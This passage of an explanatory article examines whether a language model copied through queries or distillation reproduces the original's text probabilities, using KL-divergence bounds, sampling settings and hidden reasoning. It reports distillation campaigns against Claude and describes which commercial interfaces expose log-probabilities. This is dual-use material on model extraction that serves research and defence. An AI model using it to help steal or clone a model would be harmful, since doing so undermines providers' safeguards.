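# Uses of a stolen language model that need likelihoods rather than samples

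## What is the difference between drawing text from a copied model and reading its probabilities?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It can generate a reply to a user's request, and it can also calculate the probability that it would have produced a text that already exists. A copy of a model can write well and still get these probabilities wrong. Such a copy could suit a company that wants a cheap rival to a commercial chatbot, but it may not help someone who wants to know whether the chatbot wrote a particular essay.

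The original model has probabilities p. The copy, q, is a model that someone learned by querying the original.

### How a text gets its probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole text by multiplication. For three tokens it reads

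p(x₁x₂x₃) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁x₂),

where the bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "Cats" a probability of 0.02 as an opening, "chase" 0.05 after "Cats", and "mice" 0.4 after "Cats chase". The probability of "Cats chase mice" is then 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

The products shrink quickly. A text of 100 tokens that average a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so in practice people add logarithms. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its next-token log-probabilities, measured here in nats (natural logarithms). For the cats it is −3.91 − 3.00 − 0.92, or about −7.82. The chain rule is exact, as Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, so any error comes from the model's next-token probabilities.

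### Generators and evaluators

A generator draws texts from a distribution, while an evaluator takes a text and returns its probability under that distribution. An ordinary language model can do both. To generate a text, one draws a token from the model's next-token probabilities, appends it and repeats. To evaluate a text, one feeds it in and multiplies the probabilities the model gives each successive token. Some other kinds of model can do only one of these. A generative adversarial network, a design once popular for making images, turns random noise into a picture but provides no way to compute that picture's probability.

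Even when the same copied model is used for both tasks, an error can matter a great deal for reading probabilities and hardly at all for drawing text. Suppose the original model gives "thermostats" a probability of 0.0001 after "Cats chase", and the copy gives it 0.000001. Someone would need to draw many thousands of continuations from each model to notice the difference, but anyone who uses the copy to score "Cats chase thermostats" will get a probability that is a hundred times too low every time.

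The formal distinction comes from Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994), in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. Their learner sees independent samples from an unknown distribution over strings of bits and must, in a reasonable amount of computing time and with high probability, output a good approximation to it. The output may be a generator, a circuit that turns random bits into a string, or an evaluator, a circuit that takes a string and returns its probability. To judge either kind they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

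KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)],

which is the average of log p(x) − log q(x) over texts x that the original writes. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. A hypothesis is ε-good if KL(p‖q) is at most ε, where q is the distribution of the generator's outputs in one case and the distribution that the evaluator computes in the other. (They count in bits; one bit is about 0.69 nats.)

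Whether a distribution can be learned can depend on whether the learner must generate samples or compute probabilities. In one class that Kearns and colleagues study, each output bit is the logical OR of a few hidden random bits. Their algorithm reconstructs the hidden circuit exactly from samples, which gives the learner a generator with a KL divergence of zero from the true distribution. But if a gate can have three inputs, computing the probability of a given output is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists believe is intractable.

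Another of their examples is closer to the situation of someone copying a model, because an efficient evaluator exists but the learner cannot find it. Each string contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is a perfect square modulo N with some fixed probability r. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell squares from non-squares without the primes. The learner can still generate new strings by storing its sample, picking a stored y at random and multiplying it by a fresh random square, which changes y but not whether it is a square. Under the standard assumption that no efficient test for these squares exists, the learner cannot learn to evaluate. Tewari also describes a construction by the cryptographer Moni Naor in which evaluation is easy and generation is hard.

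Less of this carries over to copied language models than it might seem. If the copy is an ordinary language model, it comes with an evaluator, and because the generator and the evaluator share one distribution q, they have the same KL divergence. By the 1994 standard, such a copy is exactly as good at evaluating as it is at generating. A difference appears only under a standard that requires more than a small KL divergence, which is an average. Tewari describes the evaluator's task as getting close to the true probability for every x, which is stricter than the KL condition that Kearns and colleagues wrote down.

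### Comparing two distributions

A toy case with only three possible texts shows how the usual measures behave.

| Text | Original, p | Copy, q | p / q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 10 |

The KL divergence is 0.5 × log 1 + 0.4 × log 0.82 + 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.15 nats. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. Here it is 0.09, the difference on text C. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance (at most the square root of half the KL, in nats), but a small total variation distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the copy gave text C zero probability and moved the remainder to B, the total variation distance would rise only to 0.10, but the KL divergence would become infinite.

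The last column holds likelihood ratios, each of which is the probability of a text under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If either the original or the copy wrote text C, the ratio is ten to one in favour of the original. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result of statistics, explains why such ratios are useful. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, none catches more true cases than the test that raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio passes a threshold.

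The lemma assumes that both distributions are fully known. Tewari treats detecting machine-written text as a test of this sort. Human writing is the default hypothesis, and the test should miss as few machine texts as possible while keeping the false-positive rate below perhaps 1 percent. The ideal test would need an evaluator for the machine and another for human writing, and nobody has the second. So the lemma gives a reason to want likelihoods, but it does not show that any practical detector is optimal. Researchers often compare practical detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

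### Copying by query and stealing the weights

*Model extraction* is the usual name for copying a model from outside. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) defines it as cloning a deployed model by repeatedly querying it and observing its outputs. According to *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker typically copies a language model by collecting its replies and training a new model on them, without access to the original's parameters.

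Companies more often speak of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely and legitimately use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but it is also done illicitly on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A joint advisory from US security agencies, reported by CyberScoop, has since called such campaigns the core of Chinese companies' AI development strategy. By October, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new defences had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. These campaigns aim to copy capabilities, so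 a laboratory that wants a model to write code succeeds once the model can do so, and has no particular reason to check whether the model's probabilities match Claude's.

Someone who steals all of a model's weights, the numbers that training sets inside it, can run the original and compute the exact probability it gives a text instead of approximating it. Queries can sometimes recover part of the weights too. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) cites earlier work that extracted a language model's entire last layer this way, but one layer is not enough to score a text.

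Some services return only text, while others report next-token log-probabilities. If a service reports them for any prefix the user submits, the user can score a text under the original model directly by making one query per token and applying the chain rule. A copy becomes useful for scoring when such access is missing, costs too much or may end.

### What the theory of copying guarantees

Samples alone are sometimes not enough for efficient learning. Kearns and colleagues showed this for probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that move at random among a limited number of states and emit a bit at each step. No efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator for these machines from samples, assuming that learning parity functions from noisy examples, a well-studied problem, is as hard as it appears to be. Recent theoretical work uses queries to get around this obstacle.

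Liu and Moitra let the learner submit the beginning of a text and receive one random continuation, which is close to what a chatbot's customer gets. They assume that the original has low rank, meaning that wherever the text is cut, the table of probabilities of every continuation given every beginning has low rank. The rank is at most S if S numbers are enough to summarise everything in the beginning that is relevant to what follows. Hidden Markov models with S hidden states, an early kind of language model, satisfy this. For any low-rank distribution, Liu and Moitra's algorithm finds, with high probability, a copy within total variation distance η of the original. The number of queries it needs grows polynomially in the rank, alphabet size, text length and 1/η. The copy comes with an efficient sampler that needs no further queries.

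The theorem therefore concerns a generator and uses a measure of error other than KL. The sampler computes next-character probabilities, so one could presumably multiply these along a given text to get its probability, but the guarantee barely constrains the result. With η at 0.01, a text whose true probability is 0.0004, like "Cats chase mice", could be assigned anything between zero and 0.0104. For a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound would be informative only if η were even smaller, which would require an astronomical number of queries.

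Richer queries have not changed the form of the guarantee. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) lets the learner ask for next-token scores after any beginning, and obtains a copy with an explicit formula for its next-token probabilities. Anyone could use that copy as an evaluator, but the theorem bounds only its total variation distance from the original. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the approach to models whose low-rank structure is only approximate, again with a bound on total variation and an efficient sampler.

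They also tested the assumption on OLMo2-1b, a small open model. The average error of a rank-d approximation to its table of scores fell roughly as d to the power −0.1, which they acknowledge is much slower than the theorem requires. They then ran a simplified version of the method on a tiny model trained on children's stories and printed some of the copy's output, including a few lines about an upset baby bear. These samples are evidence of how well the copy generates text, but testing how well it evaluates text would require scoring the same texts with both models.

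### Four uses that read probabilities

Four uses of a copied model depend, or seem to depend, on the probabilities it assigns to text. A detector of machine-written text can measure how probable a passage is under the model that may have written it. Some methods of checking for a watermark, a statistical signal that a provider plants in its model's output, compare the text with the model's probabilities. An unusually high probability for a document can be a sign that the model was trained on it. The log-probability that a model gives to an answer, often compared with another model's, can be used to rank answers or as a reward in training.

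A copy of an ordinary language model assigns some probability to any text, but that probability may differ from the original's. The copy is a faithful evaluator if its probabilities are close to the original's on the texts that a given use scores. Those texts, the test distribution, often come from somewhere other than the original, such as a student's essay or a novel that may have been in the training data. A copy is trained mainly on text the original generates, and KL divergence is also averaged over the original's text, so neither this training nor a small KL divergence shows that the copy will assign the essay a probability close to the original's. Some uses may not need the original's probabilities at all, because samples would suffice or because an unrelated model (a surrogate) would score the text just as well.

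## When does a copy report probabilities that differ from the original's?

A copy can get a probability wrong because it was trained on too little data, or because the service that supplied the data altered the original's probabilities before sampling from them. Even someone who had stolen the original's weights could get a text's probability wrong, because it depends on the prompt, which may be unknown, and on any hidden reasoning that came before the text.

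### Training on text alone

Whoever trains the copy usually has only the original's replies. A reply shows which token the original drew at each position, but not that token's probability or the alternatives. Training adjusts the copy to make the collected replies as probable as possible. With unlimited data and a flexible enough copy, ideal training would make the copy's distribution q match the original's distribution p, because the average of −log q(x) over the original's texts equals KL(p‖q) plus a constant that doesn't depend on q.

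In real collections, nearly every prefix longer than a few words occurs only once, so the copier sees a single draw from the next-token distribution. The copy has to fill in the rest by generalising from similar passages and, if the copier started from an existing model, from what that model had already learned. This can work well for common continuations, but the samples contain little information about rare ones. For example, the original gives "thermostats" a probability of 0.0001 after "Cats chase". Even if the copier collected 1,000 continuations of those two words, there would be a 90 percent chance that none began with "thermostats". In that case, a copy that put the probability at 0.000001 would fit the data slightly better than the original.

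A copier who can see all of the original's next-token probabilities would learn from one query that a token has probability 0.0001. Having the exact weights removes this source of error.

### Temperature and truncation

Many services let the customer set a temperature, τ. Before drawing each token, the service raises every next-token probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so a token that was ten times as likely as another becomes a hundred times as likely. At a temperature of zero, the service always picks the most likely token, and the samples contain no information about how likely it was.

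A copy trained on text drawn at a temperature of 0.5 will learn the sharpened distribution. A copier who knows the temperature can in theory undo the sharpening by raising the copy's next-token probabilities to the power 0.5 and rescaling them. But sharpening makes rare tokens far rarer in the training text, so the copy's probabilities for them will rest on even less data.

Truncation removes information that no calculation can recover. The common form, top-p sampling, ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their total reaches a threshold, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.99, "thermostats" would probably be discarded, and would then never follow "Cats chase" in any number of replies the copier collected. The copy would still report some small probability for it, because an ordinary language model does not give any token a probability of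 exactly zero. That number would depend on the copy's design and earlier training and would be unrelated to the original's 0.0001.

The error is modest for the tokens that are kept. Together they hold at least 99 percent of the probability, so rescaling multiplies each one's probability by at most 1/0.99. Over 100 tokens, the error is at most about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7 in the probability of the text. At a threshold of 0.95, the limit would be 5.1 nats, or a factor of about 170.

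Copiers of recent commercial models have little control over these settings. The default threshold for Claude is 0.99, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide for developers using Claude with software written for OpenAI's models. Claude 4.7 and later models accept no other value. They also reject temperatures below 1, and the interface lowers higher ones to 1. The samples are therefore drawn at a temperature of 1, with up to 1 percent of the probability missing at each step. The same guide mentions a watermark in Claude's text, which may be another difference between the samples and p, since some watermarks shift the next-token probabilities while others leave them unchanged on average.

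Someone with the exact weights can compute the probabilities for any temperature and threshold, but still has to know which settings produced a given text. If truncation discards even one of the text's tokens, the text has probability zero under the truncated distribution, though it may have an ordinary probability under the untruncated distribution p.

### The missing prompt

A chatbot's reply depends on what the user asked, and someone who wants to score an essay rarely has the prompt. If x is the prompt, y the reply and f(x) the share of users' requests that consist of x, the overall probability of the reply is an average:

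p(y) = Σ f(x) p(y | x).

In *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2025) note that researchers usually score a text with an empty prompt, and they call this incorrect. They still do it because their paper is about combining existing detectors, not improving the likelihood.

The error can be large. Suppose that users send a million different prompts equally often, and that only one of them asks for exactly this essay. The essay has a log-likelihood of −100 after that prompt and −200 after each of the others. Nearly all of the average probability then comes from the one prompt, and the logarithm of the average is −100 minus the logarithm of a million, or about −113.8. A random sample of 1,000 prompts would leave out that prompt 99.9 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be −200. An empty prompt gives the probability of the essay after no request,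 which could be higher or lower than the average.

The exact weights do not help here, because f describes the users and is not stored in the model. The provider may keep logs of requests, so it can estimate f better than a thief could. A copier who trained on the replies without their prompts would get a model that directly computes an average over prompts, but over the copier's prompts rather than the users'. If most of the copier's prompts asked for computer code, the copy would probably give essays a much lower probability than they have among the replies that ordinary users receive.

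Tokenization adds a smaller ambiguity. The same string can often be split into tokens in several ways, and its exact probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. Bahri and Wieting convert their generated tokens to plain text and retokenize it before scoring, to imitate real use. The new tokens may differ from the ones the model produced, and someone with the original's weights faces the same uncertainty.

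### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. Providers usually keep this working, the reasoning trace, hidden from the customer. If z is the trace, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x is

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over every trace the model could have written. Suppose a model must say whether some number is prime. In 70 percent of its traces it concludes that the number is prime and then answers "yes" with a probability of 0.99. In the other 30 percent it concludes the opposite and answers "yes" with a probability of 0.02. The probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.02, or about 0.70. Yet a reading taken at the moment of answering would give either 0.99 or 0.02, depending on the trace.

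The probability of a one-word answer is easy to estimate by asking the question a thousand times and counting. For an essay, one would have to sum over every possible reasoning trace, and there are far too many. Liu and Moitra write the probability of a text under a hidden Markov model as a similar sum, over every possible sequence of hidden states. A standard algorithm computes that sum exactly and quickly by working from left to right, because the current state contains everything that matters for the rest of the text. This shortcut doesn't work for reasoning traces, because each token can depend on everything before it. The OR-gate circuits of Kearns and colleagues are easy to sample but provably hard to evaluate, also because of a sum over hidden bits.

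Someone with the exact weights can at least estimate the sum over traces by sampling some traces, computing p(y | x, z) after each, and averaging the results. The estimate is correct on average but can be useless in practice. If the model drafts its essay in the trace, the final wording is nearly certain after a trace that contains that draft and extremely improbable after any other. A few thousand sampled traces will almost never include the right draft, so the estimate will nearly always be far too low.

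A copy trained only on prompts and final answers may have an advantage here, because it learns to give the probability of an answer directly, with no reasoning trace to sum over. But it has to predict in one step what the original worked out over perhaps thousands of tokens. On a hard mathematics problem, it might spread its probability over many plausible answers, while the original nearly always reaches the same one.

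### Why repeated sampling does not replace an evaluator

Without an evaluator, one can estimate a text's probability by drawing many texts from the original and counting how often it appears, but only if the text is very short. A text of 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1 nat per token has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so one would need around 3 × 10⁴³ draws to expect it to appear once.

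If the service will continue any prefix, a user can estimate a text's log-likelihood much more efficiently, one token at a time. For each position in the text, the user submits everything before it, draws the next token m times, and records how often the draw matches the actual token. By the chain rule, the logarithms of these frequencies add up to the estimate.

The cost follows from a short calculation. Let pₜ be the true probability of the token at position t. The observed frequency has a variance of pₜ(1 − pₜ)/m. A small error in a probability changes its logarithm by roughly the error divided by the probability, so the variance of the estimated log-probability is about

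(1 − pₜ) / (m pₜ).

At 1 nat per token, pₜ is e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the variance at each position is 1.72/m, where m is the number of draws. The errors at different positions are independent, so for 100 tokens the variances add up to 172/m. A standard error of 0.1 nat on the whole text, which is about 10 percent of its probability, requires a total variance of 0.01. Reaching that takes about 17,000 draws at each position, or 1.7 million in all, while an evaluator needs one pass through the text.

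The number of draws needed per position grows in proportion to the text's length, so the total grows with the square of the length, and a 1,000-token essay would take about 170 million draws. The calculation also assumes that every token is equally probable, but real texts contain some improbable tokens. For a token with a probability of 0.0001, 17,000 draws would produce fewer than two matches on average. About 18 percent of the time they would produce none, which would make the estimated probability of the whole text zero. Estimating that token's log probability to within 0.1 nat would take a million draws.

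Liu and Moitra use continuations of chosen prefixes to simulate exact probability readings, which they then use to build their copy. These readings are exact for a distribution close to the original. Liu and Moitra again measure closeness by total variation, which barely constrains the probability of a rare token.

Reasoning models cause another problem for the method. The chain rule requires each reasoning trace to appear as often as it does among responses that begin with the given prefix. If a service takes a partial answer and lets the model reason afresh, it will generate traces in different proportions, and the measured frequencies will converge to the wrong value no matter how many samples one takes.

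### What commercial interfaces reveal

Interfaces generally reveal less now than they did in 2024, when Carlini and colleagues extracted a model's last layer. In July 2025, however, Google added log-probabilities to its Gemini service for businesses. Dong (2025) explained in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that a developer could get the log-probability of each token the model chose and of up to 20 leading candidates. In Dong's example, a model classifies a restaurant review, and the labels "Neutral", "Positive" and "Negative" have probabilities of about 0.979, 0.008 and 0.004. The remaining probability, about 1 percent, belongs to tokens that the response does not list, and a copier would know only that each of these is less likely than the last one shown.

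Google's Gemini 3 models no longer return log-probabilities, and this is intended, according to a reply to J_Kvt's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities still worked on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google began limiting access to the 2.5 models to customers who had already used them. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, both released in July 2026, also ignore any temperature or top-p threshold that the customer sets. Gemini 3.6 Flash returns an error if a request ends with a partly written reply for the model to continue, which blocks the direct form of counting continuations. A customer can paste the unfinished text into an ordinary message instead, but that changes the prompt and therefore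 the probabilities.

GPT-5.4 returns log-probabilities only when the customer sets the reasoning effort to "none", and the first GPT-5 models return an error when asked for log-probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes the same rule for the next generation. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have a "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never return log-probabilities. Where log-probabilities are available, they describe the model answering without reasoning. The model's distribution is different when it reasons first, so even exact log-probabilities could be wrong for a text that it wrote after reasoning.

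Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and leaves that field of the response empty. It also does not return Claude's reasoning, and the company's own interface returns at most a summary. The probability of an answer is a sum over the reasoning traces that could lead to it, so a copier cannot collect the traces needed to calculate it. Customers cannot always switch the reasoning off, either. For example, Google offers no thinking level below "low" for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, which it released in November 2026.

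Even the interfaces that returned more information gave log-probabilities only for tokens the model generated. Google's technical reference defines the values this way, and Microsoft's reference for the OpenAI models it hosts likewise offers them for output tokens. Someone who submits an essay therefore gets log-probabilities for the model's reply but not for the essay. *Text Generation Inference*, Hugging Face's software for running open-weight models, can also return them for the supplied text if the operator turns the option on, according to *Add scores output from TGI*, a thread on the company's forum.

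## What does a small KL divergence guarantee about a single text?

A small KL divergence guarantees very little about a text chosen in advance. It limits how often the copy's likelihoods are far off on texts the original model generates, but the copy's likelihood for any particular text can still be very wrong.

The log error of the copy on a text x is

d(x) = log p(x) − log q(x).

The log error d(x) is positive when the copy understates the text's probability and negative when the copy overstates it. A log error of 4.6 nats is a 100-fold understatement. KL(p‖q) is the average of d(x) over texts sampled from the original. Positive and negative errors partly cancel in this average, so the KL divergence does not directly give the size of a typical error.

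### Overstated probabilities

However bad the copy is, it rarely overstates the probability of the original's texts by a large factor. If the copy overstates a text's probability at least N-fold, then p(x) ≤ q(x)/N, where p is the original's probability and q is the copy's. Summed over all such texts, the original's probability is at most 1/N times the copy's, and the copy's total cannot exceed 1. The original therefore has at most a 1/N chance of generating one of these texts. For example, at most 1 percent of its texts can have a 100-fold overstatement.

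This argument works because the copy's probabilities over all texts sum to 1, and it doesn't use the KL divergence. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* uses coin tosses to explain a similar result for data compression. If a fair coin produced the data, a given code has less than a one in a million chance of shortening them by more than 20 bits.

### The average size of an error

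Understatements have no such automatic limit, and here the KL divergence helps. Let m(x) be the size of the overstatement in nats, so that m(x) = −d(x) when d(x) is negative and m(x) = 0 otherwise. The absolute error |d(x)| then equals d(x) + 2m(x). Averaging both sides over the original's texts gives

average |d| = KL + 2 × average m.

The average overstatement, which is the average of m, is at most the total variation distance. Since log z ≤ z − 1, setting z = q(x)/p(x) and multiplying by p(x) gives p(x) log[q(x)/p(x)] ≤ q(x) − p(x). Summed over every text that the copy overstates, the left side is the average of m and the right side is the total variation distance, because these are exactly the texts on which q exceeds p.

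The earlier limit on total variation distance, √(KL/2), is Pinsker's inequality, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) states in an equivalent form. The proof sorts all texts into two groups, those more probable under the copy than under the original, and the rest. Recording only each text's group cannot increase the KL divergence. Suppose the first group has probability a under the original and b under the copy. The KL divergence between these two-way splits is zero when b = a, and as b rises it grows at the rate (b − a)/[b(1 − b)]. Since b(1 − b) is at most 1/4, the rate is at least 4(b − a), so the divergence is at least 2(b − a)². The total variation distance is b − a, so it is at most √(KL/2).

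Putting the pieces together,

average |d| ≤ KL + 2√(KL/2) = KL + √(2 × KL).

*f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) derives this bound the same way and credits it to the information theorist Andrew Barron. With a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, the average absolute error is at most 0.01 + 0.141, or about 0.15 nats, which is a factor of 1.16 in the probability of the text.

### Understated probabilities

The average of d is the average understatement minus the average overstatement. The average understatement is therefore the KL divergence plus the average of m, which comes to at most KL + √(KL/2). Markov's inequality turns this average into a limit on large errors. If a quantity is never negative and averages 0.08, it can reach 4.6 in at most 0.08/4.6 of cases, since otherwise those cases alone would push the average above 0.08. An N-fold understatement is an error of log N nats, so

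chance of an N-fold understatement ≤ [KL + √(KL/2)] / log N.

For a KL divergence of 0.01 and N = 100, this is (0.01 + 0.0707)/4.605, or about 1.8 percent.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a sharper limit, KL/(log N − 1), for N greater than e. In the same example it is 0.01/3.605, or about 0.28 percent. One proof applies Markov's inequality to d(x) + q(x)/p(x) − 1 instead of to the understatement itself. This quantity is never negative, again because log z ≤ z − 1. Its average over the original's texts is at most the KL divergence, because the average of q(x)/p(x) is at most 1. The quantity itself is at least log N − 1 whenever the copy understates a text N-fold.

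In the toy case with texts A, B and C, the copy understates text C tenfold, and the original writes C 10 percent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.149 nats. The limit from the average understatement is 18 percent and the limit from Chen and colleagues is 11.4 percent, compared with the actual 10 percent.

### One text chosen in advance

All these limits concern a random text from the original. For one chosen text, the KL divergence gives a limit that depends on how probable the text is. The quantity p(x) log[p(x)/q(x)] − p(x) + q(x) is never negative, and summed over all texts it equals the KL divergence. No single text can contribute more than the whole sum, so

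log[p(x)/q(x)] ≤ 1 + KL/p(x).

"Cats chase mice" has a probability of 0.0004 under the original model. If the KL divergence is 0.01, the copy can understate that probability by a factor of up to about 200 billion (26 nats) or overstate it by a factor of up to about 29. For a text with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit on understatement is about 10⁹⁸ nats. At that limit, the copy's probability would be too small for a computer to store as an ordinary floating-point number, so the limit is useless in practice.

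### How errors grow with length

By the chain rule, the log error on a text is the sum of the log errors on its tokens. KL divergence is the average log error on text sampled from the original model, so the KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the KL divergences at each position, each averaged over prefixes sampled from that model.

If a copy has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 5 nats. The copy then understates the probability of the original's texts by a geometric average factor of e⁵, or about 148. The limits on large understatements become useless, since even the sharper one gives 5/3.605 for N = 100, which is more than 1. Pinsker's inequality allows a total variation distance of 1.58, but the maximum possible is 1. To keep the whole text's KL divergence at 0.01 nats, the copy would need an average of 0.00002 nats per token. Only the 1/N limit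 on overstatements stays the same at any length.

The log error averages 5 nats, but it varies from text to text. When log errors are small, their average square is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 per token here. If the errors at different positions are roughly independent, the variance over 500 tokens is about 10 and the standard deviation about 3.2 nats. Two thirds of the texts would then have a log error between about 2 and 8 nats, so subtracting 5 from each error would still often leave the likelihood wrong by a factor of 20 or more.

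An average of 5 nats can also come from a log error of 50 nats on one text in ten and almost no error on the others. Chen and colleagues found a pattern closer to this when they trained models on a graph reasoning task with answers of different lengths. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to length, but the share of texts whose likelihood a model understated by a given factor (the "coverage profile") did not. So a large KL divergence rules out a good guarantee about a single text, but it is weak evidence that the copy's likelihoods are inaccurate for most of the original's texts.

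### Errors that researchers have measured

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured log errors directly in small models. They trained a GPT-2-type model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated it as the original. They then sampled a million texts from it, trained several copies on those texts, and compared the copies' probabilities with the original's on 500,000 new texts.

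The copies assigned most of the new texts a lower probability than the original did. This was partly inevitable, because a copy understates the log-probability of the original's texts by an average equal to the KL divergence, which is positive for any imperfect copy. The mathematics did not determine which texts would have the larger errors. The researchers found larger errors on texts to which the original assigned a lower probability, and also when they sampled from the original at a lower temperature.

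LeBrun and colleagues trained further copies on a larger set of 30 million texts, and the errors fell at first and then levelled off. In another experiment, they trained a copy repeatedly on the same million texts. After about five passes, it gave those texts almost exactly the right probabilities but still understated the probabilities of new texts. Anyone who tested such a copy on its training texts would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

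Because probabilities sum to one, a copy that understates the probability of the original's texts must overstate the probability of others. To find out which, the researchers altered the test texts by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing random tokens, up to 30 times per text. As the number of edits grew, the copy's understatement shrank to zero and then became overstatement. The copy also overstated the probability of random strings of tokens. An error measured on text generated by the original may therefore have the wrong sign for text from another source, so adding a constant would not correct it.

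These were small models trained on single sentences, and today's copies could have much smaller errors. Most of the copies studied were also trained from scratch, though LeBrun and colleagues saw the same understatement in pretrained models that they fine-tuned on the original's texts.

### A set of texts that the original almost never writes

A copy can have a tiny KL divergence and still misread an enormous number of texts. Let A be a set of texts with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ under the original. To build the copy, divide the original's probability for every text in A by e⁵⁰, which is about 5 × 10²¹, and leave the others alone. The probabilities now sum to slightly less than 1, namely to

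Z = 1 − 10⁻⁶ × (1 − e⁻⁵⁰) ≈ 1 − 10⁻⁶,

so divide them all by Z. On texts in A the log error is 50 + log Z, and on all other texts it is log Z. The KL divergence is the average of the two, weighted by how often the original writes each kind:

KL = 10⁻⁶ × 50 + log Z ≈ 0.00005 − 0.000001 = 4.9 × 10⁻⁵.

By the usual standard this copy is excellent. Its total variation distance from the original is about one in a million, so their outputs are practically indistinguishable. But the log-likelihood it assigns to every text in A is off by 50 nats. The limits derived earlier still hold because they weight each error by how often the original generates the text, and it generates a text from A once in a million samples.

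The numbers 10⁻⁶ and 50 are only examples. If A has probability a and the copy understates its log-probability by s nats, the KL divergence is about a × (s − 1) for small a. If A were a thousand times rarer, the error could be almost a thousand times as large at the same KL divergence.

### Why human writing can fall in such a set

A set that the original almost never writes need not consist of gibberish. It can contain most of what people write.

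*Perplexity* measures how improbable a text is under a model, and is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. According to *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024), the perplexity of any long text that a model generates must settle near a value set by the model's own next-token probabilities. This is because the log-probabilities of individual tokens vary a lot, but their average over a long text varies little. The texts with perplexity near that value form a "typical set", and the model almost never generates a long text outside it.

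Suppose the original model assigns its own texts an average log-likelihood of −1 nat per token, with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats. If the tokens varied independently, the log-likelihood of a 500-token text would average −500 nats, with a standard deviation of about 34. A 500-token student essay with odd phrasing, a few misspellings and the names of the student's cousins might average −1.5 nats per token, for a total of −750. That is more than seven standard deviations below the average. If the totals follow a bell curve, the chance that the original generates a text this improbable is less than one in a trillion. A copy's log-likelihoods could be off by 50 nats on every such text and add less than 10⁻¹⁰ nats to its KL divergence.

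Human writing can also be rare under the original model even when its perplexity is ordinary. A chatbot that always answers in standard modern English will almost never produce a page of a Victorian novel, even if it can predict each word on that page well from the preceding words.

None of this proves that a real copy assigns inaccurate probabilities to human writing. People who copy a model rarely choose a set of texts and deliberately corrupt the copy's probabilities on it. Many start from a model already trained on a lot of human text, which will assign a sensible probability to a student's essay. But that probability comes mostly from the copy's earlier training, and the original may have been trained differently. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* leaves how much the typical sets of different models overlap as a question for experiment. A copy's accuracy on human text also has to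 be tested by experiment.

Some guarantees carry over to texts from a source that resembles the original. If no text is more than M times as likely to come from the new source as from the original, any kind of error is at most M times as common on the new texts. With a KL divergence of 0.01 and M = 10, the copy understates the probability of at most 2.8 percent of the new texts by a factor of 100 or more, compared with at most 0.28 percent of the original's texts. Chen and colleagues prove a version that allows a few texts to exceed the factor M. For human essays, M is too large for the bound to be useful. If a student would write an essay with probability e⁻⁶⁵⁰ and the original would write it with probability e⁻⁷⁵⁰, M is at least e¹⁰⁰.

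### A bad writer can be a good evaluator

Reading a few of its outputs is a natural way to judge a copy, but it is a poor test of the copy's probabilities. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, made the point about models of images with an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Translated to text, it goes as follows. Build a copy that follows the original 1 percent of the time and otherwise writes noise, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000:

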